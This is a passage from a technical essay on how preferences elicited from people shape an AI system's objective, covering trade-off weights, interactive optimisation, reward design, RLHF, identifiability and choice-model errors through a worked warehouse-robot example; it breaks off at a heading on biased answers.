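# When Preferences Elicited During a Search for an AI System's Objective Can Be Trusted

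## How preferences are elicited during a search for an objective

Preference elicitation means asking a person, the respondent, questions to learn how they rank outcomes. People who build AI systems often do not know in advance how much of one good thing they would give up for another, so they use elicitation to search for an objective. Software proposes candidate designs or behaviours, the respondent says which is better, and the answer shapes both the next candidates and the working definition of what the system should pursue. The finished system depends on these answers, which the respondent usually gives while still learning about the problem.

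### Objectives, rewards and weights

An objective is what a system's builders want it to achieve, stated precisely enough to compare two outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the builders pass the objective to the training process as a reward function, which gives a number to what the agent does. Training then tries to maximise that number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the reward function connects to the objective. The reward function, R, scores each step, and the rewards over a whole run add up to a total, G. J is the average G that a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) can be expected to get, and it is used to rank policies.

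A plausible R can still produce a bad ranking. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for the fraction of the route it covers. Knox and colleagues point out that a car that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though they would much rather ride in the second car.

Most systems have several goals, and designers commonly combine them using trade-off weights, which are numbers that set how much one goal counts against another over a stated range of outcomes. In an invented example, engineers have trained three policies for a warehouse robot. The last two columns show each goal rescaled so that the worst of the three policies gets 0 and the best gets 1.

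| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Near misses per 1,000 hours | Speed (scaled) | Safety (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 52 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| C | 45 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy here is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. (A policy with 50 deliveries and 8 near misses would not be efficient, because B beats it on both counts.) Efficiency alone cannot settle the choice between them. If w is the weight on speed, a policy's score is w × speed + (1 − w) × safety. A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.60 − 0.13w. B is therefore best only when w is between about 0.46 and 0.53, a narrow range below which C is best and above which A is best.

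A manager who says 0.45 gets policy C, but one who says 0.55 gets policy A, which makes 15 more deliveries an hour and has six times as many near misses. Moving from 0.10 to 0.45 doesn't change the policy. The choice may be easier to think about in plain units. B is right only for someone who would give up between 1.33 and 1.75 deliveries an hour to avoid one near miss per 1,000 hours.

The weight also has no meaning apart from the range. Suppose we add a fourth policy with 60 deliveries and 22 near misses. Nobody should pick it, since A is just as fast and safer, but it doubles the range of near misses and so halves the score penalty for each one. A manager who says w = 0.5, which used to select B, now gets A.

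Some efficient options can't be selected with any weight. If B had 7 near misses instead of 6, it would still be efficient, but no value of w would select it. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper about a conversational optimiser at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, states that when the options are discrete, a weighted sum finds only the efficient points on the outer boundary of the set (its convex hull).

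Now suppose the manager compares the policies in pairs instead of setting weights, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferring A to B requires w above 0.53, but preferring C to A requires w below 0.50, so no weight fits both. Changing the formula would not help, because any rule that gives each policy a single number ranks the three in order, and these preferences form a cycle. Either one of the answers is a mistake or the manager did not apply the same standard each time.

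### Before, after or during the search

Optimisation researchers classify methods by when the person states a preference. Methods are usually called a priori if they take preferences before the optimisation, a posteriori if they take them afterwards, and interactive if they take them during it (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024, *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*).

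Stating a weight beforehand takes little computation, since the optimiser runs only once. But the respondent has to decide how much weight to give near misses without knowing what must be given up for safety in this particular warehouse. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an engineer who wants twice the power output from an energy system cannot rely on doubling the weight on power, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. The warehouse robot is a small example of the same problem.

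Hayes and colleagues would rather have the optimiser produce the whole set of potentially optimal policies, so that the decision maker can look at real outcomes and choose. If the decision maker later changes their mind, the other policies are already there. But the set can be too large for anyone to read through. One group of Ceyhan's test problems, which involve packing a knapsack to score well on three different measures, had an average of 4,928 efficient options.

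Asking during the search avoids both difficulties, at least in principle. Afsar and colleagues give the standard argument for it, which is that the optimiser generates only options of interest and shows a few at a time, while the respondent learns which hopes are feasible and adjusts. They note that such sessions often have a learning phase, in which the respondent explores, and a decision phase, in which the respondent refines a choice within a region that already looks good.

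ParetoChat greatly reduces the number of options viewed. On those knapsack problems, Ceyhan replaced the human with a language model that could look up the value of each option under a hidden formula. Using ParetoChat, the model looked at about six options per session and finished with one that ranked above 91 per cent of the others when the formula was linear, and above 84 per cent when it was not. An older interactive method, which asks for target levels on each goal, reached 98 per cent after showing 18 options in the linear case, and 97 per cent after showing 25 in the nonlinear case. A handful of options can therefore get close to the best, and looking at more helps. Because the hidden formula never changed during a session, these results are evidence about how much searching is needed, not about how well the arrangement works with people.

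Choosing questions based on earlier answers makes the search more efficient but also riskier. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2016) describes a typical scheme. The software collects some first answers without any model of the person. From then on, it fits a model to all the answers so far, ranks the possible pairs of options by how much each would reduce the model's uncertainty, and shows the top pair. A careless early answer therefore adds a wrong data point and also affects which questions come next. Ceyhan cites a 1997 review of behavioural research by Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported that the final choice may depend on the starting point and on the path through the alternatives. They also found that people return to options they had discarded, make mistakes, and often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied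 or tired.

### Interactive multi-objective optimisation

Interactive optimisation is a search in which the respondent's answers decide which options the software generates next. Methods differ in what the respondent has to specify. In the reference point method, the respondent names a desired level for each goal, and the optimiser looks for efficient options nearby. In NIMBUS, the respondent looks at a current option and sorts the goals into those that should improve, those that are fine, and those that may get worse. The respondent must let at least one goal get worse if another is to improve. E-NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately poor option and moves towards the efficient ones, so every step improves all goals and the respondent never has to give anything up.

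ParetoChat uses a language model to turn each request, made in ordinary language, into settings for the optimiser. Ceyhan reproduces a real session about a delivery plan, with 14 possible plans that the user could not see in advance. The user first asked for a balance between cost and delivery time. The software gave the goals equal weight and returned a plan at 9,000 euros and 36 minutes. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes and got a plan at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between. The software searched only between the two earlier plans and found one at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes. The user saved it and asked for a summary.

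The list did contain a 30-minute plan, at 100,000 euros. Ceyhan explains that the software held it back because the user had started by asking for balance. The user also never saw anything cheaper than 9,000 euros, although a 38-minute plan was available for 6,000. The user might have rejected that plan, but we can't tell from the session because the opening request and the phrase "in between" had already ruled it out.

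Errors can also arise when the software translates a stated preference into an objective. In a trial on past courier assignments, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay, and each time the software gave delay a large weight rather than absolute priority. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user named the technique for doing so.

### Reward design by trial and error

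Reward designers run a similar loop, often without thinking of it as elicitation. A designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, adjusts the reward, and repeats until satisfied. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and asked their authors how they had arrived at their rewards. They received replies about eight publications, and all eight described some version of this process, starting with a weighted sum and then adjusting the weights or terms by hand until the agent learned to drive acceptably. Eight replies from one field is a small sample, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is widespread elsewhere.

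Each adjustment expresses a preference, since the designer has looked at a behaviour and judged it inadequate, but it is less clear what that preference is. The designer might raise the penalty for collisions because collisions matter more than the earlier reward implied, or because this learning algorithm needed a larger penalty to learn to avoid them in the training time available. In the second case, the reward is overfitted to the test conditions and may produce bad behaviour under another algorithm or a longer training run. Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for revising a reward after watching an agent. A designer may tune extra "shaping" rewards meant only to help the agent learn, provided these stay separate from the true reward. A designer who has learned something new about what good performance is may also change the true reward, but only to reflect what they learned.

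Hayes and colleagues call the process "semi-blind" because the designer stops at the first acceptable behaviour, having seen only some of the possible weightings. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier study's. Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers choosing the weights on others' behalf. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir, for example, is guessing at a trade-off between floods and irrigation that a government should decide.

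Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) divides the automated loop into stages: generate candidate rewards, screen them for errors, train a policy on each one that passes, evaluate the policies, select a winner, and revise. In one run of a method called Eureka on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept the best and had the model revise it. Some methods, such as REvolve, use human preferences to select the winner, while others use a benchmark score or a model that judges images. Later rounds bring smaller improvements, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and those rounds mainly tune the coefficients w.

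### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs without seeing any weights or reward code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Annotators then say which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model adapted to output a score instead of text. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer is more likely to be preferred the more its score exceeds the other's.

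The objective is a learned prediction of what annotators would say, applied to many answers that no annotator has read. Lambert calls this prediction a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimize it. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers. It is still the main method where quality is a matter of judgement, such as style.

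Whether RLHF elicits preferences before or during the search depends on how it is run. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) places it close to the a priori methods, since people label a dataset and optimisation follows. That is fair for a single pass, but a developer who then collects new comparisons on the newly trained model's answers is running an interactive search, with the same dependence on earlier rounds. In both cases, RLHF differs from the other two loops in that a typical dataset pools many annotators, which makes one person's inconsistency hard to distinguish from honest disagreement among several people.

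### Reliability and validity

A respondent's answers can be unreliable or invalid. They are reliable if the respondent gives the same answers again under equivalent conditions, and valid if they reflect what the respondent would endorse as the objective. Afsar and colleagues draw this distinction for the questionnaires that researchers use to assess optimisation methods, and it applies just as well to the preferences themselves.

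In the robot example, suppose the manager's considered weight is 0.50, which selects B, and the weights the manager states are scattered around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single answer then selects B only about half the time, while the average of 25 independent answers almost always does. Now suppose the wording of the question also pushes every answer up by 0.05. The average settles near 0.55, and the robot runs policy A. More answers make that result steadier but no more correct, because averaging can remove noise around a settled preference but not a bias that all the answers share.

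"Equivalent conditions" is hard to apply to an interactive search, because the main appeal of asking during the search is that people learn. A manager who preferred A in round one and B in round five may have discovered in between that safety required a smaller sacrifice than expected, and the method is meant to allow such changes. A change counts as unreliability only if it occurs without any relevant new information, which is rarely possible to determine from a session log.

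Validity is even harder to establish. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes scoring a reward function by how well it agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the score could mislead designers if those preferences do not reflect the person's true beliefs. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat even a finished reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A reward written for familiar terrain is therefore weak evidence of what the designer wants on unfamiliar terrain. Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true objective. Because researchers lack that knowledge, they rely on indirect tests.

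| Test | With the warehouse robot | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ask "A or B?" again later, when the manager has learned nothing new | Noise, or no settled preference |
| Rewording | Describe 12 near misses per 1,000 hours as one every 83 hours | The description is driving the answer |
| Change of method | Ask for w directly, then infer it from choices between policies | The procedure is driving the answer |
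| Coherence across answers | Check whether any single w fits every choice | Some answers are mistakes, or the manager does not judge by a fixed weight |
| Prediction of later considered choices | Let the manager study each policy in operation, then choose which to keep | The elicited objective is not the one the manager endorses |

Repeating a question, rewording it, changing the elicitation method and checking for coherence all compare answers with other answers, so these tests can expose a bad objective but can't show that an objective is good. A later, considered choice comes closer to validity, though it is slow to collect and is still only another answer, given with more information. Several of these tests reflect a suspicion that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. Laboratory work on wording and method supports that suspicion.

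Designers can also build a search that never runs some of these tests. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a search in which each answer to a pairwise question eliminates the weights that disagree with it, and the next question is chosen to split those that remain. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of reward terms and only logarithmically with the precision required. The answers also never conflict, because the procedure never asks the same question twice. Shi and Knox count that as a benefit, but the search can miss contradictions such as the manager's circular preferences. After the manager answers "A over B", only weights above 0.53 remain, and all of them rank A above C. The procedure therefore doesn't ask about A and C, so the manager never gets to say "C over A" and the record looks coherent. Finding the contradiction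 would take an extra question, which would make the search less efficient.

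## What preference statements can and cannot determine in theory

Even if a respondent answered any number of questions, some objectives would be impossible to tell apart because they lead to the same answers. An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would distinguish it from every other candidate objective. Whether an objective is identifiable depends on what the respondent compares and on the choice model, the assumed rule linking the respondent's values to their answers.

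### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has the score G(A) and option B has the score G(B), the chance that the respondent picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))]

The number β describes how consistent the respondent is. A respondent with a large β nearly always chooses the better option, while one with a β close to zero chooses almost at random. For a given β, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the options are clips of an agent's behaviour, G is usually the total reward the agent collects in the clip.

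The software doesn't know the scores, so it looks for a reward function under which the recorded answers would have been likely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give the standard loss that training minimises:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. μ is 1 if the respondent chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they had no preference.

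Suppose a respondent compares the same two clips ten times and picks A eight times, with β set to 1. Equal scores give a loss of 6.93. A gap of 1.39 in A's favour gives the lowest possible loss, 5.00, because the formula then gives A an 80 per cent chance of being picked, which matches the answers. A gap of 3 gives 6.49 because it makes B's two wins very unlikely. The answers determine only the gap, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. Setting β to 2 would halve the gap. If the respondent had picked A all ten times, the answers would show that A is better but not by how much, because widening the gap would always lower the loss.

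### Reward functions that no comparison can separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, they found all the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. If none of those changes affects the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless to a designer who only wants that policy.

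One such change is potential shaping. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for reaching a loading dock and loses 1 point for every step. Potential shaping could add 1 point for each step toward the dock and subtract 1 point for each step away from it. Every complete run that starts six steps from the dock and ends there would then gain a net six points, whatever its route, so neither the respondent's comparisons of these runs nor the best route would change. In general, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ gives a number to each state. These terms cancel along a run, except for those at its two ends.

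Comparisons of partial runs can expose the bonus, because three steps towards the dock gain three points and three steps away lose three. The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for four kinds of question, with the answers collected and used in the same fixed environment. A lottery here means a known chance of one run and a known chance of another.

| What the respondent compares | Changes to the reward function that leave every answer the same | Is the best policy safe? |
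|---|---|---|
| Partial runs, with Bradley–Terry noise | New rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Complete runs, with Bradley–Terry noise | New rewards for unreachable steps; potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | Yes |
| Complete runs, with no noise | Both of those, multiplying every reward by a positive number, and sometimes others | Not always |
| Lotteries over complete runs, with no noise | New rewards for unreachable steps; the same potential shaping; multiplying by a positive number | Yes |

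Oddly, a respondent who never errs can reveal less than one who does. Suppose a robot can take the main aisle, for a certain total of 5, or a shortcut that is blocked half the time and gives 0 if blocked and x if clear. An error-free respondent ranks the clear shortcut first, the aisle second and the blocked shortcut last, whether x is 8 or 12. But the shortcut is worth 4 on average if x is 8 and 6 if x is 12, so the aisle is better in the first case and the shortcut in the second. A respondent with Bradley–Terry noise would reveal the difference by choosing the clear shortcut over the aisle about 95 per cent of the time if x is 8 and 99.9 per cent if x is 12.

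This extra information exists only if the errors have the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues warn. If a respondent presses the wrong button one time in five, whatever the stakes, every pair splits 80 to 20, and the fitted scores put the aisle exactly halfway between the two shortcut outcomes. The two routes then appear equally good, which is false whether x is 8 or 12. Collecting more answers makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

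Most designers don't need to identify the exact reward function. For example, slightly lowering a bad route's reward would change how often a noisy respondent rejects it, but not which route is best. The entries marked "yes" still hold only in the environment where the respondent's runs took place, and a reward function that is good enough there may fail in an environment that works differently. Most sources of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data in several.

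### Separating values from mistakes

All these results take the choice model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that software can't learn this model too from behaviour alone, because it would have to work out both people's values and their characteristic mistakes.

They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever turns values into actions, including every bias and blunder. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even if the observer knows that policy perfectly, every reward function remains possible, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. (A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces this behaviour will do.) Consider a manager who keeps choosing the fastest and most dangerous of three robot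 policies:

- The manager values speed and chooses well.
- The manager hates speed and reliably picks the option that serves their values worst.
- The manager values nothing and acts from habit.
- The manager values doing exactly what they in fact do, and always succeeds.

These accounts agree about every choice the manager would make in any situation, so further observation can't decide between them.

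According to Armstrong and Mindermann, choosing the simplest account would probably not pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough to generate the behaviour. The accounts based on habit and on self-imitation need little beyond that, so they are among the shortest. The account in which the manager hates speed differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so it is about as short. They argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify the size of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to say how much of each price is bias.

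The point about minus signs is close to a proof, given any ordinary programming language, but the claim that the sensible account is longer is only a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Their support for it is weaker than it looks. They show that human values and biases are complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might be one that represents the person's values, applies their biases and then acts. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they would have to include it. A parallel argument would suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, and few physicists would accept that. The paper does establish that simplicity gives no reason to prefer a set of values to its exact opposite, and that some assumption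 about people has to come from elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that a search for simplicity would favour a degenerate account.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because saying "I care about safety" is also behaviour. It is evidence of caring about safety only if people tend to say what they mean. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They also observe that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

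The assumptions may not need to be strong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, start by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That does not rule out the reversed values, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. Software can use the known tasks to learn how the person errs and correct for it in the others. The manager's employer might assume that fewer near misses are better when speed is equal. Questions that compare 12 near misses with 22 at the same speed would then measure how carelessly the manager answers.

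This was harder in practice. Shah and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence in small navigation tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the planner. Shah and colleagues also concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which limits how much the known tasks can help.

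### Errors in the assumed choice model

Most software assumes a choice model instead of learning one, and the assumed model can be wrong even when the respondent is careful. In one common model, partial return, people compare the sum of the rewards in each segment of behaviour. In another, regret, they compare how far each segment falls short of optimal decisions.

The two can rank the same segments in opposite ways. For example, the earlier robot, without the bonus, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at the dock, and it could also earn 1 point for picking up a piece of litter. Two clips each start six steps from the dock and last three steps. In the first, the robot drives away from the dock and picks up some litter. In the second, it drives straight towards the dock.

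| | Away, with litter | Towards the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return (sum of rewards in the clip) | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still obtainable after the clip | 41 | 47 |
| Total if the robot acts optimally from then on | 39 | 44 |
| Best total obtainable from the start | 44 | 44 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

With β at 1, a respondent who judges by partial return picks the litter clip 73 per cent of the time, and one who judges by regret picks the other clip 99 per cent of the time. Both clips contain three penalised steps, but only the litter clip includes a piece of litter. If the respondent judges by regret but the software assumes partial return, the software can fit the preference for the other clip only by assigning value to the steps towards the dock. A robot trained on that reward might keep heading for the same stretch of floor after the dock had moved.

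*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise in the answers. Roughly, a segment of optimal decisions has zero regret, the minimum possible, so enough comparisons show which decisions are optimal. This is useful only if people judge by regret. They might instead judge by outcome, and count a sensible decision against the robot because bad luck followed, even though the decision involved no regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose experiments include training people to follow a chosen preference model, note that the difference between judging by regret and judging by outcome largely disappears when annotators compare single responses from a language model. The difference matters more for long sequences of actions.

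Some errors in a choice model do no damage. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far a person can depart from an assumed model before software draws wrong conclusions from their actions. One standard model, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely in much the way the Bradley–Terry formula does. Software using it will still find the best actions if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one, even if the model gets all the frequencies wrong, because the most frequent action is also the best one in the fitted model.

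Getting the discount rate wrong is more harmful. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 80 per cent of its full worth, and so takes 10 points now over 12 points a step later, which are worth only 9.6 to them. Software that assumes a rate of 95 per cent infers that the later reward must be under about 10.5 points. Given a choice between that reward and one of 11 points arriving at the same time, it picks the 11, although the person would prefer the 12. Skalse and Abate find that inference is also fragile when the software has the wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even mild errors in the assumed model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

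Hong and Bhatia (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They can also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but these cases are adversarial. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound.

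Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small bias in answers can have a trivial or serious effect on the inferred gap between two options. A bias that moves a respondent from choosing A 50 per cent of the time to 51 per cent changes the gap by 0.04, while one that moves them from 99 to 99.9 per cent changes it by 2.3. Near-certain answers are therefore a poor basis for estimating how strongly someone prefers one option.

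The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby prize because they can't see a better one further off. Software that assumes the person has foresight infers from this choice that the distant prize is not much better, which it would not do if it accounted for the short-sightedness.

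### Choices under uncertainty

We should learn more about how much people care from hard decisions than from near-certain answers. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions where the facts of the case are uncertain, such as an official's decision whether to quarantine a traveller who may be ill.

Let c be the harm of confining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the harm of releasing a sick one. If the chance of illness is q, quarantine has an expected harm of (1 − q)c and release has an expected harm of q(1 − c), so quarantine is better when q is greater than c. An official who quarantines at a 30 per cent risk but not at 20 per cent therefore has a c between 0.2 and 0.3, and regards releasing a sick traveller as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as confining a healthy one. Any official would release a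 traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so we learn nothing about c from that decision.

Laidlaw and Russell also show that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough for an observer to estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where p measures how common cases are near the official's threshold. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. If every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough. Uncertainty therefore helps only if it produces cases near the threshold of the particular official being observed.

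The result also covers some imperfect decision-makers. A doctor in a busy emergency room might decide whether to treat for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data the doctor uses, the same formula gives the number of decisions needed. If not, the observer may still recover c under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the precision required.

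A better way to settle the earlier question about the shortcut is for the software to ask the respondent to choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of x or 0. Choosing the gamble implies that x is above 10. This inference assumes that the respondent weighs probabilities correctly, but it does not rely on any pattern in their mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimise expected cost and that the observer knows how the cases are distributed, and they acknowledge that real people may not follow expected utility theory. A respondent who dislikes gambling for its own sake would make x look smaller than it is.

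### Options the respondent cannot compare

Every respondent so far has either had a preference or been indifferent, but some people can't rank two options at all. Elicitation software often gives them no way to say so. In the warehouse example, policy A makes 15 more deliveries an hour than policy C but also has 10 more near misses per 1,000 hours. A manager may think speed and safety matter in such different ways that neither policy is better and the two aren't equally good either.

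If the software records this as a tie, μ is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. With a weighted sum, that means a weight of exactly 0.5 on speed, or 1.5 deliveries an hour for each near miss. The software has then recorded a precise exchange rate even though the manager said that none seems right. Forcing a choice can have the same result, because if the manager picks arbitrarily and the answers split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model again fits equal scores.

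A slight improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If policy A made one more delivery an hour, a manager who had been indifferent should now prefer A. A manager who can't compare the policies will probably still be unable to, and forced answers will keep splitting evenly. The software can fit that pattern only by treating the manager as error-prone.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options, who may answer at random and later reverse the choice, will look irrational to a system that expects complete preferences. The paper notes that RLHF for language models usually collects such forced choices. It focuses on systems that should defer to people. A system that mistakes incomparability for irrationality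 may have less reason to defer.

Software could store a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose the manager will call one policy better only if it scores higher at every weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6. Policies A and C are then incomparable, and they remain so when A gains one delivery an hour. The manager would still prefer A to an equally fast policy with more near misses. A system that stored the range could act on the clear cases and refer the rest to the manager, but a system that stored only a weight of 0.5 would have no record of which cases were unclear.

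### Preferences that no weighted sum can express

Software that uses the wrong formula for the objective can misrepresent a respondent's preferences even when they are complete and consistent. For example, the version of policy B with 52 deliveries an hour and 7 near misses is efficient, but no weight gives it the highest score. On the earlier scales, it gets 0.47 for speed and 0.50 for safety, while policy A gets 1 and 0 and policy C gets 0 and 1.

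B loses at every weight w on speed. Either A or C always scores at least 0.5, while B scores 0.50 − 0.03w, which is below 0.5 when w is positive. When w is zero, B scores 0.5 and C scores 1.

Now suppose the manager judges each policy by whichever goal it serves worse. A and C each score 0 and B scores 0.47, so the manager always prefers B to both. A weighted sum ranks B above A only if w is below 0.48, and B above C only if w is above 0.52. No weight does both, so software that fits a weighted sum will treat some of the manager's answers as mistakes. If the manager makes both comparisons equally often, the best-fitting weight falls a little under 0.5 and ranks C first, even though the manager always preferred B to C.

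More answers would not help, because no set of weights governs this manager's preferences. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that such weights exist. It combines the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of goals and shows that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of goals and to the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

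A manager who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing when the weighted sum ignores B. If the warehouse ran policy A for 47 per cent of the time and policy C for the rest, it would average about 52 deliveries an hour and 6.7 near misses, which is slightly better than B. The objection to the weighted sum holds if the warehouse has to run one policy, or if the manager thinks it matters that near misses would be six times as frequent on some shifts as on others.

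Other formulas can select policy B. Ceyhan notes that suitable achievement scalarising functions, which score options against a target, can represent every efficient option if the solver is exact. A simple version picks the option with the smallest worst shortfall. With a target of 1 on both goals, A and C each miss by 1 on one goal, while B misses by at most 0.53, so this version picks B. But if the software can choose among several formulas, it can fit more patterns of answers, including some caused by mistakes, and it may need many more answers to tell an unusual preference from a careless answer.

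## Simulations of how inconsistent answers affect a search

Each answer in a search helps decide which questions and options come next, so a single mistaken answer can keep respondents from ever seeing the options that would have led them to correct it.

How much a mistake harms the search depends on how the software uses each answer. Researchers often study this with simulated respondents, which are programs that judge options by a hidden formula and sometimes make errors. Because the researchers know the formula, they can measure how far the search ended from the best available option.

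### Discarding weights or making them less likely

Suppose the warehouse manager's true weight on speed is 0.50, which makes policy B the best. The software starts by allowing every weight from 0 to 1. It presents A and B, and the manager picks A by mistake.

Under the discarding rule that Shi and Knox describe, the software then deletes every weight below 0.53, including the true one. A is the best of the three policies at every remaining weight, so B cannot return. Later careful answers can lower the estimate to 0.53 but no further.

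A probabilistic rule keeps every weight and makes some of them less likely. If all weights are equally likely at first, the probability that A beats B is 0.47, the share of the range above 0.53. The software also needs an assumed error rate, say 20 per cent. When the manager picks A, it multiplies the probability of each weight above 0.53 by 0.8 and of each weight below 0.53 by 0.2, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives

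P(A beats B) = (0.8 × 0.47) / (0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.53) = 0.78

If the manager later says "B over A", the two multiplications cancel and the probability returns to 0.47.

| Answers about A and B | Weights left after discarding | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0.47 |
| One for A | 0.53 to 1 | 0.78 |
| One for A, one for B | None | 0.47 |
| Seven for A, three for B | None | 0.996 |

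This tolerance requires extra questions. If the manager correctly says "B over A" and "B over C", the discarding rule identifies B as best after those two answers. With an assumed error rate of 20 per cent, the same answers raise the probability that B is best only from 7 to 23 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes eight correct answers, four to each question. But the discarding rule needs every answer to be right. If the manager makes independent mistakes 20 per cent of the time, the true weight has an 11 per cent chance of being kept after ten questions. With a 5 per cent error rate, the chance is 60 per cent.

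Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities whatever order the answers come in, but order still affects a search because the software chooses its questions based on earlier answers. After a mistaken "A over B", it may turn to policies that look more promising than B. A contrary answer would cancel the mistake, but the manager can only give one if the software asks again.

### Biased answers

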